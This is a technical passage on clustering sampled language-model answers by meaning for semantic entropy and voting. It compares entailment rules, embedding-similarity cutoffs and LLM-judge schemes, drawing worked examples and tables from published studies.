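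The agreement is lower than in Kuhn and colleagues' check, partly because the two studies measured different things. McCabe and colleagues compared finished clusters, where one misplaced answer makes many pairs wrong. If 99 of 100 equivalent answers are in one cluster and the last is alone, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong.

The result suggests that leaving out the question does little harm, but the classifier without the question was compared with a different judge that had it, so the effect of the question can't be separated from the effect of the judge. The test questions also make the omission easier. When every answer names a continent, a judge can tell that "Asia" and "Africa" differ without seeing the question. Classifiers trained on MNLI also tend to treat fragments as statements, which is logically wrong but useful here. Answers such as "No" depend much more on the question. Including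 the question adds only a few words to each input, so it is the safer default unless a test on similar questions shows that it does not help.

### Strict and loose rules

The strict rule requires entailment in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues use it, as do Farquhar and colleagues in their main experiments. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used the looser rule described earlier, which also accepts pairs with entailment in one direction and neutral in the other.

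| Verdicts in the two directions | Example answers to "Which river flows through Vienna?" | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment and entailment | "the Danube", "Danube River" | Same | Same |
| Entailment and neutral | "the Danube and the Wien", "the Danube" | Different | Same |
| Neutral and neutral | "the Danube", "a slow, wide river" | Different | Different |
| Contradiction and contradiction | "the Danube", "the Rhine" | Different | Different |

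The table omits two combinations because they are logically impossible for sensible answers. If one answer entails another, both can be true together, so the second cannot contradict the first. Contradiction also holds in both directions or in neither, so a pair cannot be a contradiction one way and neutral the other. A judge that returns either combination has made a mistake in at least one direction. Counting these cases gives a rough check on the judge without hand labelling. It also follows that the loose rule's ban on contradictions only removes pairs on which the judge was inconsistent.

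The loose rule makes up for a judge that misses entailments. Suppose two answers are true paraphrases and the judge recognises entailment 90% of the time in each direction. If the errors are independent, the strict rule accepts the pair with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the judge labels its misses as neutral, the loose rule rejects the pair only when the judge misses both directions, so it accepts the pair with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since wording that causes an error in one direction will often cause one in the other. The gap is therefore probably smaller, but the loose rule still accepts more true paraphrases. This is why Farquhar and colleagues used it with DeBERTa, which recognised slightly fewer matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

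In his post, Schrier tried the biography procedure on a text about himself and kept the strict rule, although the task needs the loose one. Under the strict rule, a claim written as a full sentence does not match a one-word answer. He therefore replaced the claim with the short answers that GPT-4o had drawn from it while writing the questions. The comparison is still with the claim, but only in a shortened form.

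Short answers also split. One question asked about his role at his current institution. The answer drawn from the claim was "Professor", the three fresh answers were "Professor at Fordham University", and GPT-4o put them in two clusters. These four answers alone have an entropy of 0.56 under the strict rule and 0 under the loose one, although the question didn't ask for the institution. Other splits in his output arose because Schrier clustered the answers to six different questions together. "Fordham University" and "Chemistry", for example, belong in separate clusters because they answer different questions.

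The loose rule merges vague answers with precise ones, so a clustering procedure may put rival answers in the same cluster, such as the two birth years that both match "Leeds". The strict rule keeps the vague answer separate, so it suits samples with the same form and level of detail, such as a set of names. The loose rule suits comparisons between a full claim and a short answer, as long as the short answers are specific enough to tell rivals apart.

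### Answers that break the test

Many false splits happen when the strict rule is applied exactly as written. The BSkyB date and its year are one example, and added remarks also cause false splits. Schrier asked GPT-4o who makes the best pizza on Arthur Avenue and got ten answers, which formed nine clusters. Three answers named Full Moon Pizzeria, but GPT-4o gave the one that began "opinions vary" its own cluster. Two answers named only Zero Otto Nove, but they were also put in separate clusters, since one called it "widely acclaimed" and the other reported that "many people say" it is the best.

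Clustering by restaurant instead gives seven clusters, including a separate one for the answer that offered "Roberto's or Zero Otto Nove". The top-cluster share rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the semantic entropy falls from 2.16 to 1.83. The error hardly matters here because both entropies indicate high uncertainty. It would matter if all ten answers had named Full Moon but each had added a different remark, because the strict rule could then give near-maximal uncertainty even though the answers agreed on the restaurant.

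A stronger judge of entailment may not prevent this kind of split. "Opinions vary, but many people believe that Full Moon makes the best pizza" contains a claim that a plain recommendation lacks, and a perfect judge would detect the difference. A weaker judge might miss it and produce the more useful cluster. This may be part of why GPT-4o-mini split more equivalent answers than the small classifier did in McCabe and colleagues' comparison, although one set of questions is weak evidence for that. It is better to keep the extra material out of the test, for instance by extracting the restaurant's name or asking for short answers.

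Negation is a more dangerous problem because it leads to false merges. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The drug does not lower blood pressure" share nearly all their words, so a judge that relies on word overlap may put them in the same cluster. The vote then counts both answers as support for the same claim. Double negatives can cause the reverse error, where a judge separates answers that agree, such as "It is not impossible" and "It is possible".

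The accuracy figures from Kuhn and colleagues are little evidence of how well the judge handles negation, because short trivia answers are mostly names, places and dates and seldom contain one. Anyone whose questions have yes-or-no answers can test this by writing a negated copy of each of a few dozen sampled answers and checking that the judge returns contradiction in both directions.

Long answers make the strict test hard to pass, because everything in each answer has to follow from the other. Suppose two answers make five claims each, and each claim has a 90% chance of following from the other answer. If these chances are independent, the pair passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even though the answers agree on most points. With ten claims each, the probability falls to 12%. The published accuracy figures come from much shorter text. Kuhn and colleagues' trivia questions mostly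 have answers of a few words, McCabe and colleagues capped every response at 100 tokens, and the answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments were single sentences. For longer passages, comparing one claim at a time avoids the problem but requires the extra steps of the biography procedure.

The test also requires a judge that can handle the language of the answers. MNLI contains English sentences, and the model card for the DeBERTa-v3 classifier lists English as its only language. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.utils.deberta module* uses Microsoft's MNLI-trained DeBERTa-large by default and offers a separate multilingual classifier that the user has to select. A program that keeps the default will still return verdicts on German or Hindi answers, without warning the user that the classifier was not trained on the task in those languages.

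Samples can also mix languages. A model asked a question in German may answer "die Donau" in some samples and "the Danube" in others, and only a judge that handles both languages can match them. A multilingual classifier or a general language model can attempt this, but Kuhn and colleagues measured their 93% and 95% on English answers, and a judge in another language needs its own hand-labelled pairs.

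## Comparing answers by embedding similarity

Some embedding models handle many languages at once, so "die Donau" and "the Danube" can land close together without a multilingual entailment judge. More often, people choose embeddings because they cost little and give a degree of similarity instead of a label. The procedure has three steps:

1. A model computes the embedding of each answer unit.
2. Software scales every list to length one and computes the cosine for each pair.
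3. A cutoff or a clustering algorithm sorts the answers into groups.

Comparing answers by embedding similarity requires running a neural network only once per answer, to compute its embedding. With entailment, the number of classifier calls grows with the square of the number of answers, as noted in *HEDGE* (2025), which presents a method for answers to questions about images. A pool of 256 answers needs 256 embeddings or up to 65,280 classifier calls. *VideoHEDGE* (2026) therefore recommends embeddings for large pools of answers.

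Embeddings may not save computation when there are few answers. If ten answers all agree, a program that compares each new answer with one member of each cluster needs only 18 entailment calls. The DeBERTa-large classifier has roughly 400 million parameters, whereas some recent embedding models have 8 billion, so embedding the ten answers with one of those takes more computation than the 18 calls. Embedding models with 100 to 500 million parameters still take less.

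### What a cutoff does to three answers

Clustering software usually uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine. In the toy embeddings from the river example, the distance is 0.2 between "the Danube" and "Danube River", 0.4 between "Danube River" and "the Rhine", and 1 between "the Danube" and "the Rhine".

DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) takes a radius and a minimum number of points. An answer is a core point if at least that many answers, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other share a cluster. Any other answer joins the cluster of a core point within the radius, or is labeled noise if there is none.

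Agglomerative clustering starts with each answer in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. It stops when the closest two are farther apart than a cutoff, or when a chosen number of clusters remains. Under average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the mean distance over all pairs of answers with one from each cluster.

| Radius or cutoff | DBSCAN, minimum of two points | Agglomerative, average linkage |
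|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All three answers are noise | Three clusters |
| 0.3 | The Danube wordings together, the Rhine as noise | The Danube wordings together, the Rhine alone |
| 0.5 | All three together | The Danube wordings together, the Rhine alone |
| 0.8 | All three together | All three together |

At a distance threshold of 0.5, DBSCAN and average linkage produce different clusters because DBSCAN links answers in a chain. "Danube River" is within 0.5 of both other answers, so DBSCAN puts all three in one cluster, even though the embeddings of the other two are at right angles. Average linkage takes the mean of the Rhine answer's distances to the two Danube wordings, 0.4 and 1, and keeps the Rhine separate because the result, 0.7, is above the threshold.

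When clusters count as votes, each DBSCAN noise point should count as its own cluster. The Python library scikit-learn labels every noise point −1, so a program that counts labels would treat unrelated answers as one cluster, possibly the largest. Setting the minimum number of points to one also makes each of these answers its own cluster.

### Choosing the cutoff

The same cosine indicates different degrees of similarity in different models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared cosines with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1, for sentence pairs from a benchmark. Pairs rated below 0.2 mostly got cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family of models gave them 0.6 to 1. A cutoff of 0.75 that works for one model could merge unrelated answers under another.

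Putting the question in front of each answer, as the entailment test does, tends to raise all the cosine similarities because the texts then share more words. Anyone who changes the embedding model or the text format has to set the cutoff again.

People who know the language can help set the similarity threshold. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They computed semantic entropy with LaBSE, an encoder that gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Two answers could share a cluster if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.75, a threshold the team chose after an internal evaluation by native speakers.

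This is better than copying a default, but a single cutoff for five languages assumes that LaBSE's cosines have about the same scale in each. The answers also varied in form. Questions about capitals and countries called for a few words, while multiple-choice questions called for a letter followed by a 20-word explanation. If the software embeds the whole response, the letter that decides the answer is a tiny part of the text, so two responses that pick different options for similar-sounding reasons could have a cosine above 0.75.

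Datta and colleagues found that in the lower-resource languages, the detectors' accuracy fell much less than the models' accuracy on the questions. However, they compared semantic entropy with two other detectors, and a classifier that read the model's internal activations did better than the methods based on sampling. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether 0.75 was a good choice.

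*HEDGE* and *VideoHEDGE* instead choose the cutoff with the highest AUROC, which *VideoHEDGE* measures on a validation set. This requires questions with known answers. It also has the same weakness as choosing an entailment judge by its AUROC, because a cutoff that works well for flagging wrong answers can still group answers badly by meaning. For voting, it is safer to have people label pairs of answers as same or different and choose the cutoff that best separates them. Small changes in the cutoff can matter. McCabe and colleagues found that widening the DBSCAN radius from 0.1 to 0.15 sharply lowered agreement with a person's sorting.

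### Close in topic, opposed in meaning

No similarity cutoff can work if contradictory answers are closer together than paraphrases are. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that what a model treats as similar depends on its training. A model trained for search learns to put texts on the same topic close together, including a sentence and its denial.

In an example Cao gives from the benchmark, raters gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96. Nine recent embedding models gave the pair cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.93 to 0.97. Eight models scored the negation as closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

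Cao then had software negate the first sentence of every pair in the benchmark's training set. Among pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, the negation was closer to the first sentence than the second sentence was about 23% of the time, averaged over the models. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, this happened 52% of the time. Every sentence had a cosine of at least 0.6 with its negation, and a cutoff low enough to accept most paraphrases would also accept many negations.

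In a comparison that did not control for the number of words changed, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) attributes part of this effect to word changes, since a negation inserts one word while a paraphrase may replace most of them. Reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 controlled comparisons, so the uncontrolled result does not show that embeddings ignore negation.

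For clustering, though, the uncontrolled comparison is the realistic one, because sampled answers vary freely in wording. A paraphrase may share few words with the other answers, while a contradiction may differ from them by only one word. Asking for answers in a fixed form should help by reducing this variation.

Longer text makes the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example sentence of about 50 words on grants for Fulbright scholars. Under SONAR, a sentence encoder from Meta, the sentence with "not" inserted had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, while a version that differed by two words but kept the meaning had a similarity of 0.96.

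Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Investor Alice a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. A model chose correctly if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Thirteen models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied with how the numbers were written, from 62% on decimals such as 0.5 down to chance on four-digit integers.

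The test requires more than clustering does, because the model has to place the right number near "over 15%". A model could fail the test and still put 20% and 5% far enough apart to count as different answers. The result is therefore indirect evidence about clustering, but it gives little reason to trust cosine similarity when the answers are amounts.

In ordinary use, fewer answers differ by a single "not" or digit. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) compares embedding similarity with a judge's verdicts on 505 answers about drug manufacturing, and the correlation was only 0.28. Of the 77 answers that the judge marked wrong, 22 had above-median similarity. Another 196 answers were correct but had below-median similarity, mostly because of the split at the median. About half of all answers must fall in the lower half, and only 77 were wrong, so at least 174 correct answers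 would be there with any similarity measure.

Researchers have tried to make embeddings more sensitive to negation. Cao compares sentences with their paraphrases and negations to find which embedding dimensions respond to negation, then gives those dimensions more weight when computing the cosine. This leaves the model unchanged, and Cao reports significant gains on tests of negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the encoder on contrasting sentences that a language model wrote. Neither method targets numbers. A simple safeguard is to extract the numbers and negations from each answer, convert dates and units to a standard form, and block any merge between answers whose numbers or negations differ.

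### The case against strict entailment

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, have the opposite worry. They argue that bidirectional entailment splits answers over trivial differences in wording and so exaggerates uncertainty. They print three pairs that fail the test with DeBERTa-large but have high cosines under sentence-BERT, an embedding model:

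| Question | Difference between the answers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| What do mitochondria do? | One adds "in the body" | 0.974 |
| What happens when you heat ice? | Each puts melting and boiling in a different order of words | 0.893 |
| What do mammals have in common? | One adds "like humans and dogs" | 0.927 |

Most people would accept all three pairs, so the complaint about the strict rule is fair. But two of the answers add information, and the loose entailment rule would accept those pairs if the classifier found that the longer answer entailed the shorter one. The table also has no pair that should be rejected. Cao's negations scored 0.93 to 0.97 with other embedding models, about the same range as these paraphrases.

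Grewal and colleagues also trained a network to predict an answer's embedding from the question alone. In another table in the paper, the predicted embeddings for the capitals of England and Australia have a cosine similarity of 0.83, although the answers are London and Canberra. This is one example and the embeddings are predictions, but it again shows different answers getting a high similarity because they share a topic.

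Their replacement for semantic entropy avoids clusters altogether. Semantic embedding uncertainty is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of sampled answers:

SEU = 1 − (2 / (M(M − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here M is the number of answers and eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. The three river answers have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so their uncertainty is 1 − 1.4/3, or 0.53. This score has no cutoff, so it can't falsely split or merge answers, but it also produces no clusters to vote with. A contradiction that barely changes the embedding also barely raises the score.

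Grewal and colleagues tested embedding uncertainty with three models of up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short questions, drawing five answers to each question at temperature 0.5. Its AUROC matched or beat that of semantic entropy for every model and question set. On one set, they also compared the two measures at the cutoffs that maximised the difference between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. For Llama 3.1 8B, embedding uncertainty accepted 78% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%. The difference was 0.52 for embedding uncertainty and 0.49 for semantic entropy. It was 0.54 against 0.49 for Phi 3.5 and 0.41 against 0.33 for Mistral 7B.

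They read the lower acceptance of right answers as a sign that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. The evidence for that is weak, since semantic entropy also accepted fewer wrong answers, and a more lenient cutoff would have raised both rates. Part of the average cosine's advantage may come from finer ranking. When all five answers to a question share a cluster, semantic entropy is zero, so it cannot rank such questions, whereas the average cosine still varies. The experiment supports using the average cosine as a confidence score for short answers, but it doesn't show that embeddings are better than entailment for telling whether answers mean the same thing.

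Later work has followed the same path. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) also replaces the entailment stage with embedding similarity.

### Embedding-Based Agreement

*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) proposes Embedding-Based Agreement, a method that chooses an answer from where the sampled responses concentrate. It embeds each response with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and builds a full agglomerative tree using average linkage and cosine distance. It chooses where to cut the tree using silhouette analysis, which scores how well separated the clusters are. It then returns the member of the largest cluster closest to the centroid, the average of the cluster's embeddings.

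They sampled 512 responses to each input at temperature 0.7 and drew subsets of 4 to 256, repeating each draw 50 times. The tasks were HumanEval (programming problems with tests), MATH500 (competition maths) and summarising 1,000 CNN/DailyMail news articles. They scored the summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

The baselines were a random response, universal self-consistency (the model reads all the responses and picks the most consistent one), and self-certainty (which scores each response from its token probabilities). The table gives accuracy in per cent, or ROUGE-1 times 100 for the summaries.

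| Task and model | Random response | Agreement, 16 samples | Universal self-consistency, 16 | Self-certainty, 16 | Agreement, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3 8B | 83.5 | 87.3 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 88.1 |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 61.9 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 63.9 |
| MATH500, Qwen3 8B | 84.5 | 88.7 | no result | 87.0 | 89.9 |
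| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 29.7 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen3 8B | 27.8 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

The method beat a random response every time, by a wide margin on maths and by less than one point on summaries. Its lead over the other methods is less uniform than the paper suggests. With four or eight samples, universal self-consistency did better on code with Llama and on maths with Qwen. As the number of samples grew, it did less well or the samples no longer fit in the model's input, while agreement kept improving or levelled off. The text also gives a gain of up to 17 points on maths, but the tables show about 12 with full responses embedded and 16 with only the extracted final answer embedded.

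Exact-match voting also works on maths, so both inputs can be compared with it. With 256 samples from Llama, embedding the full response reached 63.9%, embedding the final answer reached 69.2%, and exact-match voting reached 71.9%. Reasoning text evidently adds variation unrelated to the answer. With only four samples, embedding the final answer beat exact-match voting, by 60.1% to 58.2%. A likely explanation is that embeddings match different ways of writing the same result, which helps when there are few votes, but also merge different numbers, which does more harm as the number of samples grows. Deng and colleagues had found that the same embedding model scored 54% on their number test.

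Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried skipping the clusters and returning the response closest to the average of all the embeddings. This did as well as clustering for Llama, at 63.87% against 63.85% with 256 samples, but worse for Qwen, at 85.3% against 89.9%. They nevertheless conclude that it does nearly as well for both models. For Qwen, the simpler rule gained less than one point over a random response, so most of the improvement came from clustering.

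The gains were similar with a different embedding model, from Google's Gemma family. They were smaller for larger language models and disappeared for summaries by Qwen3 32B. Using the language model's own internal activations instead of a separate embedding model usually lowered the score by one or two points, though the drop was nearly four on maths with Qwen3 8B and 256 samples. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) likewise found, for questions about images, that a separate sentence encoder captured agreement among answers better than the answering model's activations.

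### Why silhouette analysis cannot find unanimity

For each answer, the silhouette score compares a, the mean distance to the other members of its cluster, with b, the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), or 0 for an answer alone in its cluster, and the method chooses the partition with the highest average score. The score is undefined when there is only one cluster, because b requires a second. Ontalvilla and colleagues describe no separate test for that case, so the method as described always returns at least two clusters.

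The score depends on the ratio of distances, not their size, so it can be almost as high when all the answers agree as when one differs. With the river embeddings for "the Danube", "Danube River" and "the Rhine", grouping the two Danube wordings gives scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.43. If "It is the Danube", at (0.96, 0.28), replaces "the Rhine", all three answers agree and the distances between them are 0.04, 0.064 and 0.2. The method still groups the two closest answers and leaves "Danube River" on its own, with an average score of 0.39.

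The forced split does little harm when the goal is to choose an answer, since either cluster would return the Danube, but it distorts a confidence score much more. Ten unanimous samples can have a top-cluster share of at most 0.9 and a semantic entropy of at least 0.33. If the split is even, a question that the model always answers the same way could look as uncertain as one on which it gives two conflicting answers.

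A program can avoid this by first checking whether all the answers are close enough to count as one cluster. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which uses embedding clusters to estimate confidence, checks how compact the clusters are. It also uses the Davies-Bouldin index, another measure of separation that needs at least two clusters, and stops adding clusters when a further split brings little improvement. A compactness check works on a single cluster, but someone has to choose the cutoff, which again depends on the embedding model.

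## Asking a language model which answers match

Voting on free-text answers requires knowing whether two texts give the same answer. Entailment and embedding similarity are proxies for this, but a program can also ask a language model directly. The prompt can state which differences count, so this method needs neither entailment labels nor a similarity cutoff tied to one encoder. Each call can include two answers, a new answer with the existing clusters, or the whole list.

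### Two answers per call

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use yes/no questions as part of a system that decides whether a model should answer at all. They fine-tune five adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters learn from the same data under different settings, so they tend to disagree where the data leaves the answer open. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability that any adapter gives it is higher than the highest probability that any adapter gives a rival. An answer's probability is split among its wordings, just as the Danube's votes were, so the system has to group the wordings first. It does this in four steps:

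1. Software puts the candidate answers in lower case, strips punctuation and articles, and combines any that are then identical.
2. The most probable candidate starts the first cluster and becomes its representative.
3. The software takes the other candidates in order of probability and asks each adapter whether the candidate and a representative give the same answer to the question.
4. The candidate joins a cluster if all five adapters say yes to its representative. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.

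With vote counts in place of probabilities, the ten river samples need only seven comparisons. Tidying leaves five distinct strings. The string "rhine" has four votes and starts the first cluster. The string "danube" then needs one comparison, and "danube river", "it is danube" and "elbe" need two each.

The verdict comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the adapter's reply. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match. Manchingal and colleagues point out that this rule picks the more probable of the two words, so nobody has to tune a cutoff. However, a judge biased towards "yes" will merge too many answers at 0.5, and only labelled pairs can reveal the bias. A pair that scores near 0.5, such as 0.52, is a good candidate for a second opinion.

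Requiring all five adapters to agree makes false merges rarer and false splits more common. If each adapter recognises a true paraphrase 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five accept it only 77% of the time. In practice the errors overlap because the adapters share one underlying model, so there are fewer false splits than this but also weaker protection against false merges. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in the shared model can survive even when every adapter agrees. They also build a coarser grouping by counting two answers as possibly the same if at least one adapter matches them, then linking these pairs into chains. The difference between the two groupings indicates the adapters' uncertainty about which answers have the same meaning.

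With a yes/no question, answers can match despite differences that break strict entailment, such as the "opinions vary" remark that split the votes for Full Moon Pizzeria. But the judge model also decides how much detail must match, and Manchingal and colleagues warn that answers with different levels of detail can end up in the same cluster. If the exact date matters, the prompt should include that requirement.

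Whether two answers mean the same thing doesn't depend on their order, so a language model can judge each pair in one call, while two-way entailment needs two. But the prompt has to list one answer first, and the score may change with the order. Averaging the scores from both orders removes this dependence but doubles the number of calls.

Reading the score also requires token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the same method to judge whether an answer is true, and discard replies in which neither "True" nor "False" is among the most likely first tokens. A similar problem arises when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because the first token is then not the verdict.

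### Evidence on the yes/no clusters

Manchingal and colleagues report that the adapters' groupings fell between those produced by a loose and a tight cutoff for embedding clusters. That is reassuring, since the yes/no judge had no cutoff to tune, but it doesn't show that the groupings were right. They also measured how well several scores detect Gemma 2 9B's own errors. The table gives the AUROC on three sets of questions with free-text answers. Both semantic entropy rows use 16 samples from the unmodified model, and the embedding cutoff is the one that favoured embedding clustering.

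| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, embedding clusters | 0.646 | 0.736 | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy, entailment clusters | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| Five adapters averaged, entropy of the first token, no clusters | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 |
| Full method with yes/no clusters | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 |

Entailment clusters beat embedding clusters on two sets and tied on the third. The full method did best, but little of its lead over semantic entropy can be credited to yes/no judging. The fine-tuned adapters beat both versions of semantic entropy without clustering, and on TriviaQA with a passage the full method added only 0.003 to their score. The full method also finds its candidate answers by search instead of random sampling, and the scores with adapters are for detecting errors in a different set of answers. A fair test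 of yes/no judging would cluster the same samples by entailment, by embeddings and by yes/no judging.

### One answer per call

Matta and colleagues instead ask the judge to label each answer. Each call contains the question, one answer, and the labels from earlier calls. The judge either picks an existing label or writes a new one, as short and specific as possible. For the river samples, the labels would be "Danube", "Rhine" and "Elbe".

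Several of their instructions guard against particular errors:

- A label for a numeric answer must include the number, which helps keep answers of 12 and 15 apart.
- The judge must not recompute or verify the answer. A judge that corrects a wrong answer as it reads would file the answer with the right ones and so hide a disagreement.
- If the response says that the model doesn't know, the label is "Unknown". Matta and colleagues then leave refusals out of the count.

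This lets the judge extract the answer from a long response and match it in one step. However, the judge compares later responses only with the labels, so it can't separate two answers by a detail the label leaves out. If the first response names the Danube Canal and the judge shortens that to "Danube", it will put later answers about the main river in the same cluster.

### The whole list in one call

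The scheme that needs the fewest model calls puts the question and all the answers in one prompt and requests a cluster number for each answer. The five distinct river strings, "the Danube", "Danube River", "It is the Danube", "the Rhine" and "the Elbe", should be numbered 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Testoni and Calixto used GPT-5-mini this way for medical answers, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses a similar clustering prompt.

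When the judge gives each answer a cluster number, the result is always a valid partition, even if the judge's idea of sameness is inconsistent. The judge also sees every answer before it assigns a number, so it can choose one level of detail for the whole list. But if the list contains "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 November 1998", the judge must put "1998" in one cluster, and the numbers don't show that the choice was arbitrary. Pairwise questions would reveal the conflict if the judge matched "1998" with both dates but didn't match the dates with each other.

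The order of the answers in the list can change the clusters because a language model writes its reply one token at a time. Each cluster number depends on the numbers before it, so an early error can spread. Shuffling the list and running the prompt again is a simple way to check for this. Several shuffled runs also give each pair of answers a graded score, the fraction of runs in which they share a cluster. Two answers that share a cluster in four of five runs score 0.8.

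Dropped answers are easier to catch. If the judge returns only a list of cluster numbers and skips the third answer, every later number gets matched to the wrong answer. The remedy is to number the answers, ask for a reply that pairs each answer's number with its cluster in a parseable format such as JSON, and check that every answer appears exactly once. Without the check, one dropped Danube answer would turn the 5 to 4 win into a tie.

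Lost answers also distort confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* can base its confidence on the size of the largest cluster and the number of samples outside it. For the river these are five and five, which gives an average confidence of 0.5. Losing one Danube answer lowers this to 0.44 if the software counts only the nine answers that came back, or to 0.4 if it still assumes ten. If the software sends each distinct string once and keeps the vote counts itself, the judge doesn't have to track repeats. The check then matters more, because dropping one string can lose several votes.

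Long inputs limit the scheme further. Ten short answers fit easily in a prompt, but 256 responses of 400 tokens each total 102,400 tokens, before the instructions. Universal self-consistency hit the same limit in Ontalvilla and colleagues' tests. Extracting the final answers first usually solves the problem. If it doesn't, software can cluster the responses in batches of 16 and send one representative of each cluster to a last call that merges clusters across batches. For 256 responses this takes 17 calls, if the representatives fit in one prompt. Errors within a batch carry over because the last call receives only the representatives.

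### Counting the calls

The number of calls depends on how many answers match. The table assumes ten answers with ten different wordings.

| Scheme | Calls if all ten agree | Calls if all ten differ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question for every pair | 45 | 45 |
| Yes/no question against representatives | 9 | 45 |
| The same, with five adapters | 45 | 225 |
| Two-way entailment against representatives | 18 | up to 90 |
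| One answer per call, filed under labels | 10 | 10 |
| Whole list | 1 | 1 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to how many tokens a method uses. Asking about every pair makes the judge read each answer nine times, while the whole-list prompt contains each answer once. But a yes/no reply needs only one token, while the judge in the labelling scheme writes out its reasoning, and Matta and colleagues allowed it up to 4,096 tokens per call. Waiting time also differs, because software can send all 45 pairs at once, but each labelling call has to wait for the labels from the previous one.

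### How accurate the judges are

Matta and colleagues use a Qwen model as their judge. To defend this choice, they state that audits of language-model clustering on short factual questions found about 94% accuracy, and that most of the errors were wordy refusals wrongly split into separate clusters, not mistakes about substantive answers. They cite *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, but the main experiments in that paper form clusters with a DeBERTa entailment classifier, not a language model. The 94% figure is therefore weak support for the Qwen judge.

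Even if the 94% figure is accurate, many questions could still have misplaced answers. If each answer has a 94% chance of landing in the right cluster and the errors are independent, all ten answers to a question are placed correctly only 54% of the time. If the errors really are concentrated in refusals, a program can avoid many of them by removing refusals before clustering. Wordy refusals are easily split into separate clusters because each may give a different reason or mention different facts. A refusal that the judge fails to recognise then counts as an answer in its own cluster and lowers every other cluster's share.

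The most direct evidence on how the judge's size matters comes from Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. They used a judge to decide whether a model's answers matched reference answers, since counting shared words fails on pairs such as "The early Polish state" and "Poland". They compared Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters, and found an average difference of 1.4% in accuracy over several evaluation sets. The small model was usually stricter, rejecting less obvious rewordings. They chose it because it was faster and cheaper.

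Clustering is similar to grading against a reference, but where a strict grader marks some right answers wrong, a strict clustering judge produces false splits that add up over the list. Suppose the small judge misses an extra 1.4% of true matches, and ten answers all mean the same thing. With nine independent comparisons against one representative, the chance of at least one extra split is about 12%. This is acceptable for picking the largest cluster, since a cluster of nine is still the largest, but it would make some unanimous questions look slightly uncertain.

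The average also doesn't show how often the two judges disagree. Two judges can each be right 95% of the time and still give different verdicts on up to 10% of pairs, if they make mistakes on different pairs. A small judge is a reasonable default for names, dates and short phrases. For answers with many aliases or technical paraphrases, it is worth comparing the small judge with a larger model on a sample of pairs. Factors other than size matter too. McCabe and colleagues found that a small entailment classifier did about as well as GPT-4o-mini.

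### When the answering model is also the judge

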